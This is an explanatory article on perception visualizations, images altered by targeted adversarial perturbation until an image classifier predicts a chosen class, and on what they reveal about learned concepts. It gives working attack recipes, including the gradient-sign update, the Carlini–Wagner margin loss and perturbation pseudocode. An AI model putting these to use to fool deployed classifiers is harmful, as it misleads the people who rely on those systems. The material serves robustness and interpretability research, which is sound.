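# Perception visualizations made by adversarial perturbation: what they show about the concepts image classifiers learn

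## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the idea of showing what a network perceives

A perception visualization is an image altered in small steps, computed from a trained image classifier, until the classifier predicts a class the researcher chose in advance. The researcher interprets the changes as a picture of what the classifier associates with that class. The technique combines research on fooling classifiers with research on explaining them. In both, "perceive" is shorthand for which inputs lead to which outputs, and the method does not depend on the network having experiences.

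### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a picture 100 pixels on a side, which takes 30,000 numbers. Many research networks take pictures 224 pixels on a side, or 150,528 numbers. Each possible picture of that size is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and nearly all of these pictures look like television static.

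An image classifier is a function from such a list to a label. In Hanada's example, the label is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The designers choose the general form of the function, which has many adjustable parameters called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled photographs until the outputs agree with the labels. Since nobody specifies what a cat looks like, whatever the network has learned about cats is stored in the weights, which people can't interpret directly.

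A typical classifier does not jump straight to a label. It first computes a raw score for every class, called a logit. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it produced 1,000 logits for each picture. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If S(c) is the logit of class c, its probability is

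P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)),

where the sum runs over all the classes k. The results are positive and add up to 1. With two classes only the gap between the logits matters: equal logits give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The formula also lets the probability of "cat" rise while the cat logit stays where it was, because the other logits have fallen. Simonyan and colleagues preferred to work with logits for this reason, and they report that the pictures they got by raising the probability were less distinct.

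### The input gradient

The gradient of the cat logit with respect to the input shows how to change a picture so that the logit goes up. It has one entry for each of the picture's 150,528 numbers, which gives the rate at which the logit changes as that number grows. A large positive entry marks a value to increase, a large negative entry marks a value to decrease, and an entry near zero marks a value that barely affects the logit. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one calculation, which is much faster than nudging each number separately and rerunning the network. Training also relies on backpropagation, but it uses the results to adjust the weights, whereas a visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

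Simonyan and colleagues explain the gradient using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights of such a classifier fully describe how each input number affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given picture a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The approximation gets worse with distance from the picture. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, caution that the gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the picture and that large vision models have very noisy gradients. To change a picture a lot, one therefore takes a short step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

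### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed from the network's own gradients, that moves the prediction where its maker wants it. The standard example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They computed the gradient of the training cost for a network called GoogLeNet. This cost grows as the output moves away from the correct label. They kept only the sign of each entry in the gradient and shifted every number in the picture by 0.007 in the direction that raised the cost, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

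Nobody had asked for a gibbon. The step only pushed the picture away from "panda", and "gibbon" is where it ended up. A targeted perturbation names the destination. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, sets the two formulas next to each other, and they differ in a label and a sign. The targeted version computes the cost for a chosen label t instead of the correct one, and steps so as to lower it:

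x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)),

where x is the original picture, L the cost, ∇L its gradient with respect to the picture and ε the size of the shift. Perception visualizations use the targeted kind, since they need a class to make a picture of.

Such small shifts can have a large effect because there are so many of them. For a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues show that shifting each input by ε in the best direction raises the score by εmn. For example, with 150,528 inputs, a shift of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, enough to turn a tie between two classes into near-certainty. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.03, because its positive and negative effects largely cancel. The high probabilities that result don't mean the classification is reliable. When the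 same researchers perturbed handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers of this type, even when they do well on test photographs, "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. After a decade of attempts to remove this weakness, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe it as unsolved in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and judge even the best-defended networks to be well short of human vision.

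### Turning the attack into an explanation

If someone alters a photograph of a dog until a network outputs "cat", the difference between the two pictures must be what changed the output, because only the pixels changed. If the network had learned to identify cats by their ears and whiskers, one might hope to see ears and whiskers appear. The person altering the picture can stop when the network gives dog and cat about equal probability, or continue until it gives cat a probability close to 1. Either way, the alteration is a possible indication of what the network counts as a cat.

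The same reasoning has a history outside image recognition. A bank's algorithm turns down a loan, and the applicant learns that it would have approved her with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer. This is a counterfactual explanation: it explains a decision by giving the nearest case in which the decision would have gone the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed such explanations for automated decisions, notes that an adversarial perturbation is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both as one problem, which is to find the input x′ that makes

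d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

as small as possible. The first term is the distance from the original input, the second is the distance between the network's output and the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between them.

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) asks why, if the two procedures are formally equivalent, one yields explanations and the other baffling noise. Freiesleben answers that an adversarial example has to be misclassified relative to the true label, while a counterfactual explanation need not be, and that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be somewhat further away. On this view, part of the difference lies outside the network, in the label a person would give. Freiesleben illustrates this with pairs of handwritten digits. In one pair, a change to the line at the lower left turns a six into a five, which makes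 sense to a human reader. In another, stray dots around a zero are enough for the network to classify it as a five. However, the two pairs come from different studies, and the method that produced the readable one uses typical examples of each class to keep its results realistic, which may explain some of the readability.

An unreadable visualization has not necessarily failed, because the way a model decides may not resemble anything a person would recognize. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression with one weight per pixel, trained to tell threes from sevens. The most damaging perturbation for such a linear model is known exactly and is given by the sign of each weight. Shifting the pixels by 0.25 in this pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern accurately reflects how the model decides, yet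 a person looking at it would not readily guess that it had anything to do with threes and sevens.

In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues found it paradoxical that a network whose internal representation was supposedly alien to human vision should do human visual tasks so well. They suspected that a perturbation computed for one photograph reflects that photograph as much as the network. They therefore computed a single perturbation that pushed a range of pictures towards the target label, and concentrated it on the regions that most strongly activated the network's deeper layers. Patterns recognisable as parts of the target object emerged, even from networks with no special training against attacks. Akhtar and colleagues took this as evidence that the gap between machine and human perception is smaller than others had claimed. The concentrating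 step uses only the network and the perturbation, which counts in its favour, but it is also a choice about which parts of the signal to emphasise.

### Heat maps, and another technique with the same name

The more familiar way to explain a classifier's answer is a heat map, which colours a photograph according to how much each region contributed. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heat maps as the most prevalent way of presenting this information. One method covers part of the picture and checks how the probability of a class changes. In an example from Farhadi and Pratt's *Lecture 8* (2026), for a University of Washington course, the probability of "elephant" is 0.95 with one patch covered and 0.75 with another. Simonyan and colleagues make a heat map from the input gradient. They drop the sign of each entry and keep only the largest of the three colour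 values at each pixel. This discards the direction and colour of the change, which a perception visualization keeps.

The loss matters when two classes depend on the same region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species, where heat maps are nearly identical because they tend to highlight the head or upper body for every species. In *Perception Visualization*, Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2021) show a photograph for which the heat maps for "cat" and "laundry basket" are essentially the same. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) and Fel and colleagues make the general criticism that these maps show where in the picture a network finds something, but not what it finds there.

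Giulivi and colleagues use "perception visualization" for a different technique, which reconstructs the photograph from the classifier's activations instead of perturbing it toward a target prediction. They train a second network, a decoder, to rebuild the original photograph from the activations in the classifier's deepest convolutional layer, a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A heat map for the relevant class then masks the reconstruction, leaving it visible where the map is strong and fading it to white elsewhere. For a neon sign that the classifier had labelled a television, the reconstruction shows a rectangular object like a screen. They tested the pictures in a survey of about 100 people. Their method shows how the classifier has encoded one particular photograph, as rendered by a decoder that has learned what photographs look like. From this point on, "perception visualization"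 refers only to a perturbed image, made without a decoder.

### Three things "the learned concept" can mean

Goodfellow and Akhtar disagree partly because the claim that a picture shows the network's concept of a cat is ambiguous.

The concept of a cat can mean the set of all inputs that the network classifies as cats. Salvatore and colleagues call this set the perceptual manifold of the class and define it as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, whose tiny photographs consist of 3,072 numbers each, the set extends in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with roughly ten for real photographs of a class by the same measure. It includes static that no person would call a cat. An altered image that reaches 0.9 belongs to the set whatever it looks like, while an image stopped at 0.5 lies outside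 it. Goodfellow's verdict that the network classifies things as members of a class when they plainly are not is about the concept in this sense.

The concept of a class can also mean the inputs that the network scores highest for that class. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted it to increase the logit of a class, with a penalty on large pixel values. They described the results, for classes such as goose, lemon and dalmatian, as the notion of the class that the network had captured. One image often shows several aspects of the object's appearance. The highest-scoring image is not a typical example, though, and it depends partly on the penalty.

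The concept can also be the features that the network uses on real photographs. Fel and colleagues examined a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a network had labelled "shovel". Their analysis traced the label to dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and to something like ski trousers, which people wear to shovel snow. Farhadi and Pratt use the example of a well-known classifier of wolves and dogs that turned out to be detecting snow. Snow is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training photographs but isn't part of what people mean by a wolf.

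A perturbed image shows only how the network classifies that particular image. If an altered picture of a dog gets the output "wolf", the network classifies that picture as a wolf, whether the alteration looks like fur, snow or nothing at all. Testing whether snow affects the output for ordinary photographs requires adding or removing snow in those photographs and checking whether the output changes.

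## How the image is computed for a mid-point or a full-confidence target

A program that makes a perception visualization needs a trained network whose weights stay fixed, a starting image x₀, a class c and a target prediction t, which is the probability the network should give to c at the end. With a mid-point target, t is 0.5 and the network ends up undecided. With a full-confidence target, t is close to 1, and in practice researchers settle for a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.99. The program then repeats a few lines:

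```
x = x0
repeat up to N times:
    p = probability the network gives class c for image x
    if p is close enough to t: stop
    g = gradient of loss(p, t) with respect to x
    x = x - a * g / length(g)          # a step of length a
    x = x0 + shrink(x - x0, budget)    # stay within the budget
    x = clip(x, 0, 1)                  # stay a valid image
return x
```

The loss grows as p moves away from t, so a step against its gradient brings p closer to t. Dividing the gradient by its length gives every step the same length a. The "shrink" line enforces the perturbation budget, the largest change from x₀ that the researcher allows. The "clip" line limits every pixel value to the range from 0 (no light) to 1 (full brightness), since an image file cannot hold values outside it. Steps of fixed length usually overshoot a mid-point target. Repeatedly halving the straight line between the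 last two images can then locate the target, because p varies continuously with the pixels and must equal 0.5 somewhere on that line.

Many programs replace the budget with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise the distance from x₀ plus a constant times the loss, which is the same form as Freiesleben's equation for counterfactual explanations. They look for the smallest constant that still changes the label. This finds roughly the nearest image that meets the target, whereas the loop above returns the first one it reaches, which may be further from x₀ than necessary.

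### The starting image

If the program starts from a photograph, the result contains both the photograph and the alteration, and the researcher can subtract the photograph from the result to see the alteration alone. The alteration must then both add evidence for the target class and outweigh the evidence for whatever the photograph shows.

Starting from a blank image, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their class images, removes the second task. They added the average of all the training images at the end, because they had subtracted it from every image during training. However, a blank image is not neutral for a classifier that has to choose one of its classes. Carlini and Wagner tried all-black and all-white images on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network already classified the black image as a 1 and the white image as an 8, so no change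 was needed to reach a 1 from black or an 8 from white.

The same experiment shows how much the image depends on the optimiser. An earlier, weaker attack, also starting from a black image, had produced pictures in which people could clearly recognise the digits 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the same labels with smaller changes, and none of its digits was recognisable. The earlier digits were recognisable partly because the weaker attack had not found these smaller changes.

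Random noise is another common starting point. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making pictures of what parts of a network respond to, uses it. The article cautions that optimisation generally produces one extreme example, which may show only one aspect of what the network recognises. The class "dog", for example, covers both close-ups of faces and whole animals in profile. Starting from several different photographs is one way to show more of these aspects, though the article reports that the first attempt to do so had limited success.

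### Norms, valid pixels and smoothing

A budget needs a measure of distance, called a norm. Carlini and Wagner compare the usual ones:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the differences are.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The choice of norm affects how the changes look. An L0 attack makes strong changes to a few pixels, visible as specks. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Carlini and Wagner needed to change 16 on average to make the network classify an image as a randomly chosen digit. An L∞ attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and on MNIST it had to shift pixel values by up to 0.16. An L2 attack makes the largest changes to the pixels with the largest gradients. For a network trained on large colour photographs, Carlini and Wagner could produce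 any label they wanted by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

None of these norms measures how different two pictures look to a person. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, show two images from the same network, a ship that could pass for a car at first glance after a change of L2 length 1.12 and a horse that is still plainly a horse after a change of length 1.2. Two visualizations made with the same budget are therefore comparable only in the numerical size of their changes.

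Clipping pixels to the valid range turns the perturbation away from the gradient direction, because some values stop changing while others continue. Paiton and colleagues examined two earlier studies that relied on perturbations at right angles to each other, and found that on 100 MNIST images, no pair was still exactly at right angles after clipping. Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w instead. They also round the finished image to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, because rounding can undo changes as small as theirs.

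A researcher who applies none of these restraints except the valid range usually gets what *Feature Visualization* calls a neural network optical illusion, full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The article traces part of this to the layers that shrink the image inside the network, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. There are several ways to suppress it:

- Blurring the image at each step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes fine noise. It also weakens real edges.
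- Randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step favours patterns that work in many positions over those that depend on exact pixel alignment.
- A model trained on real photographs can restrict the search to realistic images, at the cost that nobody can be sure whether a detail came from the classifier or from that model.

*Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021) also limits how much the perturbation changes the activations inside the network. As the limit covers more of the higher layers, the perturbation becomes more compact and better localised on the object.

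For that network, a smoothed image that reaches the target confidence is as much a member of the class as a noisy one that does. But the researcher imposed the smoothness, so it does not show that the network relies on smooth shapes.

### How the target enters the gradient

With two classes, let z be the logit of the target class minus that of the other class. The softmax then simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

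The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the target,

L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − t) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them cancels the awkward factor and leaves

dL/dz = p − t.

The gradient with respect to the image is therefore (p − t) times the gradient of z. The gradient of z depends on the network and the current image. The target t appears only in (p − t), where it sets the size and sign of the change to the image.

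If the starting probability p is 0.018, the first factor is −0.48 with t = 0.5. It shrinks to zero as p rises to 0.5 and changes sign beyond that, so an image that overshoots comes back. This makes the mid-point a natural place to stop. With t = 1, the factor is −0.98 at the start, −0.5 at the mid-point and −0.01 when p is 0.99, but it never reaches zero, because p equals 1 only for an infinite gap. The image keeps changing for as long as the program runs, so its appearance depends on when the researcher stops. Setting t to 0.99 gives a stopping point, but nothing in the network distinguishes 0.99 from 0.9 or 0.999, whereas at 0.5 the more probable class changes.

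With two classes and steps of fixed length, both targets produce the same sequence of images up to the mid-point, so the mid-point image is an earlier frame of the full-confidence run. This no longer holds exactly if the program adds a distance penalty, carries momentum from one step to the next, or handles more than two classes.

With squared error, ½(p − t)², the factor p(1 − p) does not cancel as it does with cross-entropy, so the derivative with respect to z is (p − t) · p(1 − p). This factor peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.018 it is about 0.018, so the initial gradient is more than fifty times smaller than with cross-entropy. At p = 0.99 and t = 1, the gradient's magnitude is only about 0.0001. A program whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore barely changes the image at the start and stalls near the end, when the stall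 is easy to mistake for a finished image.

Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem using a loss with a mid-point target: 0.5 − p while p, the target class's probability, is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target digits, it succeeded in only 55% to 71% of attempts, depending on how they kept the pixels valid. A loss based on the gap between logits succeeded every time. They attribute the failures to how little the probability changes near the original image. For a loss of this kind, the average gradient was about one millionth there and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A weight on the loss that is large enough to start changing the image is therefore far too large once the image has changed, and the optimizer takes poor steps because the distance penalty has too little effect.

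They also found that the target logit rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. This helps explain why confidence can rise abruptly during an attack, which can look like sudden recognition. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) plots a network's confidence during an attack on large photographs. Confidence stays low for dozens of steps, turns sharply upwards at step 63 for a dog and step 70 for a parrot, and ends near 99%. A steadily rising logit is enough to produce such a curve. If p starts at one in a million, z is −13.8. It has to rise by 11.6 for p to reach 0.1, but only by another 4.4 for p to reach 0.9. The steep part of the curve therefore need not correspond to anything new in the picture. Because confidence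 rises so quickly there, a program that saves an image only every ten or twenty steps can miss the mid-point.

### A worked example

The effect of the target is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where z = w · x + b. The gradient of z is the weight vector w, wherever the image is. Suppose that the starting image has z = −4, so that p = 0.018, and that w has length 2. Each unit of distance in the direction of w raises z by 2, and no other direction raises it faster. The shortest change that brings the gap to a chosen value z* is

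δ = (z* + 4) · w / ‖w‖²,

and its length is (z* + 4) / 2.

| Target prediction | Gap z* needed | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

For a linear classifier, all four changes point in the same direction. The perturbation for 0.99 is 2.15 times the perturbation for 0.5, so the two look identical when the contrast of each is adjusted to fill the available range. The full-confidence image has more contrast than the mid-point image but no additional content. In a deep network, the gradient of z can change direction as the image changes, so any new shape or texture that appears between the two targets must come from non-linearity. Some of that non-linearity may come from the program's clipping rather than from the network, because once a pixel reaches black or white, the rest of the change has to come from other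 pixels.

In research on robustness, the distance between the two images is called boundary thickness. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) defines it using a line from an image to an adversarial version of it. The thickness is the length of the part of the line where the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies between two chosen levels, averaged over many images. For a linear classifier, the paper proves that the thickness is the difference between the logit gaps at those two levels, divided by the length of w. In the example above, the stretch from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 has a thickness of 4.6 / 2 = 2.3, which is the difference between 4.3 and 2.0.

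Yang and colleagues measured boundary thickness for several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, using 320 random images at a time. They measured between the points where the two class probabilities differed by 0 and by 0.75, which with only two classes would correspond to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.875. Networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had thicker boundaries than networks trained without it, as one would expect from a formula that divides by the length of w. Training on blends of two pictures, with labels blended to match, made the boundaries thicker still. The boundaries became thinner each time the training program reduced its step size. So the distance between a network's mid-point and full-confidence images depends partly on how the network was trained, even when the photographs and classes are the same.

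Distance and confidence are also linked near the end of a network, where the last layer is linear. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) calculates limits for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier that represents each picture by 768 numbers before the final layer. In the space of those numbers, any picture at least 5.07 from every decision boundary gets a top probability of at least 90%, and any picture within 0.42 of a boundary gets at most 60%. The average distance was 5. These limits apply to distances in that space, where a short distance can correspond to a large or a tiny change in the pixels.

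### The mid-point with many classes

A network that is undecided between two classes gives each a probability of 0.5 only if there are no other classes. Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 2, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 17.50, so the probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The network is undecided between the top two classes, but neither has a probability of 0.5. With the other logits unchanged, the first class would need a logit of 2.31 to reach 0.5, which would make it clearly more probable than the second.

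The two definitions of a mid-point, a tie between the top two classes and a target probability of 0.5, differ more as the number of classes grows. If a network with 1,000 classes gives two of them a logit of 5 and all the others 0, the top two tie at a probability of 0.11 each. To reach 0.5, one of them needs a logit of 7.04 with the other logits unchanged. An image with a target probability of 0.5 can therefore be well inside the target class, so a description of a mid-point image should state which definition the researcher used.

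Paiton and colleagues define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs that give them equal logits. A mid-point image also requires checking that no third class has a higher logit. Logits of 2, 2 and 3 meet the definition, but the network assigns the third class a probability of 0.58.

The loss has to match the definition. A natural choice is cross-entropy with a target of 0.5 for each of two classes and 0 for the rest. The derivative with respect to each logit is again its probability minus its target, which for logits of 2, 2 and 1 gives −0.08, −0.08 and +0.16. The program therefore continues past the tie, raising the top two logits and lowering the third. If the loss were instead the squared difference between the top two logits, it would be zero at any tie, and the program would stop there.

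A mid-point image, to which an ordinary classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for cat, might contain recognisable features of both animals or might have lost the features of both. Logits of 5 and 5 give the two classes equal probabilities, and so do −5 and −5. The logits give a clue to which has happened, but their absolute level has no fixed meaning, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax output. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, point out that an ordinary classifier's probabilities cannot show whether an image fits both classes or neither, because they always add up to 1. They trained a different type of network, which estimates how likely the image itself is under each class, and its output does separate the two cases.

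### Raising a logit or a probability

A program can raise the target class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes. If the logits are 2, 2 and 1, reducing the second to 0 raises the first class's probability from 0.42 to 0.67. The gradient shows how much of the push goes into lowering other logits. When a program raises the logarithm of the target's probability p, the upward push on the target's logit is 1 − p, and the downward push on each other class's logit equals that class's probability.

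Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog with probability 0.95 and as a cat with probability 0.02. If the target is "cat", the program initially pushes the cat logit up with strength 0.98 and the dog logit down with strength 0.95, so about half of the initial push goes into lowering the dog logit. A patch of blurred fur in the result might therefore be there because it lowers the dog logit, not because it resembles a cat.

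An optimiser can raise the softmax probability of "cat" by lowering the logits of other classes instead of raising the cat logit. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this by maximising the cat logit alone. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but suggests that the reason may instead be that optimising through the softmax is harder. It adds that probabilities can work well when a strong model of natural images constrains the picture.

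A single logit has no mid-point. A cat logit of 6 may go with a probability of 0.9 or 0.01, depending on the other classes, and the logit can in principle rise without limit. A researcher who raises the logit still has to check the probability to know when to stop. A compromise is to use the gap between the target's logit and the largest rival's, which is zero at a tie and needs no softmax, although suppressing the leading rival still increases it.

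### The Carlini–Wagner margin

Carlini and Wagner build their attack on this gap and add a setting, κ, for how far past the tie the image should go. If Z(t) is the logit of the target class and Z(i) that of any other class, the loss is

f = max( max Z(i) − Z(t), −κ ).

f is positive when another class scores higher than the target and zero when the two tie. Once the target's score exceeds the highest other score by κ, f stays at −κ. Raising the target's score further does not lower f, so only the distance penalty still affects the image, pulling it back towards the original. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments, so those images are mid-point images in the sense of a tie. A larger κ moves the image towards full confidence.

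κ measures a lead over the strongest rival and does not fix the probability. With two classes, a lead of 4.6 means 0.99. With 1,000 classes and all the rivals level with one another, the same lead means 0.09. In practice only a few rivals are usually close, and the probability lies nearer the upper figure.

Mackowiak and colleagues came closest to comparing the two targets directly. They gave each of 200 photographs a random target class and ran this attack on their networks with κ at 0.01, 1 and infinity. For a ResNet-50, a widely used ordinary classifier, the average confidence in the target class was 67%, 84% and 100%, respectively. The average change per pixel was 0.008 at the lowest setting and 0.056 at the highest, and the noise was clearly visible only at the highest. They were testing robustness, so they did not examine whether the stronger pattern looked more like the target.

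The low setting also produces images past the mid-point. A lead of exactly 0.01 would give the target class a probability of at most 50.3%, but the reported figure is 67%. The images evidently overshot the margin, and the program stopped before the distance penalty brought them back. An experiment comparing mid-point and full-confidence images should check the network's actual probabilities rather than rely on the setting.

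At infinite κ the attack does not lead to a typical example of the class. Mackowiak and colleagues designed a network that represents each class by a central point in an internal space, so they could follow the path of an attack there. They found that confidence is not necessarily highest nearest the target's centre, because it depends on how much closer the image is to that centre than to the others. To reach very high confidence, the attack had to move the image far outside the region that real photographs occupy.

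Higher confidence does make an image more informative in one respect. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and tested whether images made to fool one would also fool the other. The success rate rose steadily as the confidence parameter κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. An image close to the tie may depend on peculiarities of the network used to make it. A high-confidence image evidently exploits something both networks have learned, though that shared pattern need not be meaningful to a person.

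### Targeting a concept inside the network

The target need not be one of the network's own classes. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, aim at properties that people define, such as whether a handwritten digit contains a closed loop. They run many labelled examples through the network, record the activations in one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from those activations. Then they keep both the network and the probe fixed and change the input x to x′ so as to minimise

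λ₁ · |P(L(x′)) − o| + λ₂ · d(x, x′).

Here L(x′) is the layer's activations, P is the probe's output, o is the output the researcher wants, d is the distance from the original, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The target o could be set to a mid-point value, although Hammersborg and Strümke always push the property towards its maximum.

When the researchers changed pixels directly, they got large amounts of faint noise, which produced the desired probe output but didn't help them understand the probe. For images, they therefore change a compressed code, which a second network turns back into a picture. One example used a classifier of small grey pictures of clothing, and the property was how light the garment is. With λ₁ fixed at 1, they set λ₂ to 0.1, 0.75 and 5 and got very different pictures from the same garment. They suggest generating many versions with different λ weights. This is sensible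 because a single picture could reflect those weights as much as the network.

Hammersborg and Strümke's example without images is easier to interpret because nothing has to be decoded. They used a network trained on Californian housing data and a probe that detected the number of bedrooms per occupant. The perturbation for one group of homes raised the average number of bedrooms by 1.6 units, but the average number of rooms of all kinds by 9.0. They conclude that the network's representation of the ratio is entangled with the total number of rooms. One would hope that images could reveal similar entanglements, for instance that a network's "stripes" come with grass. However, a probe shows only that a property can be read from a layer, not that the network uses it to choose a label.

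### How far away the mid-point is

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance from ordinary test images to the nearest decision boundary, and how many different directions lead there. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. They did this for an ordinary network and for a robust network, which is one trained to give the same answer under small adversarial perturbations.

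For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.1 in the first direction cut accuracy from 95% to 51%, and a change of 0.25 cut it to 2%. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in the image, alters each by just over one brightness level out of 255. The robust network still classified 80% of images correctly at 0.25, 65% at 0.5 and 36% at 1. For half of the images, the mid-point was therefore within about 0.1 for the ordinary network and several times further away for the robust one.

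These are distances to the nearest class, and a chosen class can be much farther away. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on large photographs, the average distance to a tie was 0.32 when any wrong class counted, 0.96 for a randomly chosen class, and 2.22 for the class to which the network originally gave the lowest probability.

In the ordinary network, a change of 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions brought accuracy to zero. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions in between. Each direction gives a different mid-point image, and the patterns in any two of these images are at right angles. A single mid-point image is therefore one of at least fifty candidates that are nearly as close, and its pattern is weak evidence of what the network associates with a class unless the other candidates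 show something similar.

These measurements are compatible with those in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), although that paper concludes that the boundary passes close to an image in only one or a few directions. It compares attacks with random noise, and shows an image that keeps its label under random noise about ten times as long as its smallest successful attack. But random noise divides its length among all the dimensions. With 3,072 of them, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack contributes, on average, less than a fifth of that attack's length in any particular direction. The image could therefore keep its label under such noise whether the boundary is close in one direction or in fifty. The direct search by Paiton and colleagues is better evidence for the number of directions.

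They also measured how sharply the boundary bends. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, much more clearly in the directions that an attack finds than in random ones. Where the boundary is flat, neighbouring mid-point images have nearly the same gradient. The gradient may still turn as an image moves away from the boundary towards full confidence, so one has to measure it separately along that path.

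## Images from ordinarily trained networks

An ordinary network can classify an image with near-total confidence when people see only static. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called such pictures fooling images and made many of them with an evolutionary algorithm that doesn't use gradients. For each class, the program stores the image that the network has given the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly makes a random change to a copy of a stored image and keeps the result for any class in which it scores higher than the current image. Starting from random pixels, the program took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that a digit classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, although none of them looked like a digit.

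The researchers also attacked AlexNet, a network trained on the 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and found it harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the images looked like static and the median confidence across the classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. They then had the program evolve a formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, instead of storing every pixel separately. This method favours symmetry and repetition. With the same network, median confidence reached 88% after a quarter as many generations, and the images contained fragments of the target class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Someone who did not know the intended class would still not have named it.

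The formulas were capable of producing recognisable objects. Visitors to a website had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often matched the name people had given the result. But the program only had to find features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and for a baseball, stitching is enough. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element, the confidence often fell slightly, which showed that the extra copies had raised the score. They concluded that such networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of an object. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* raises the same doubt about images made by following gradients.

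### How much of image space belongs to a class

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the size of a class's perceptual manifold, the set of images that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. To draw each sample, they started with uniform random noise, followed the gradient of the class's log probability, clipped the pixels after each step, and stopped when the probability passed 0.9. They used no perturbation budget or smoothing. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

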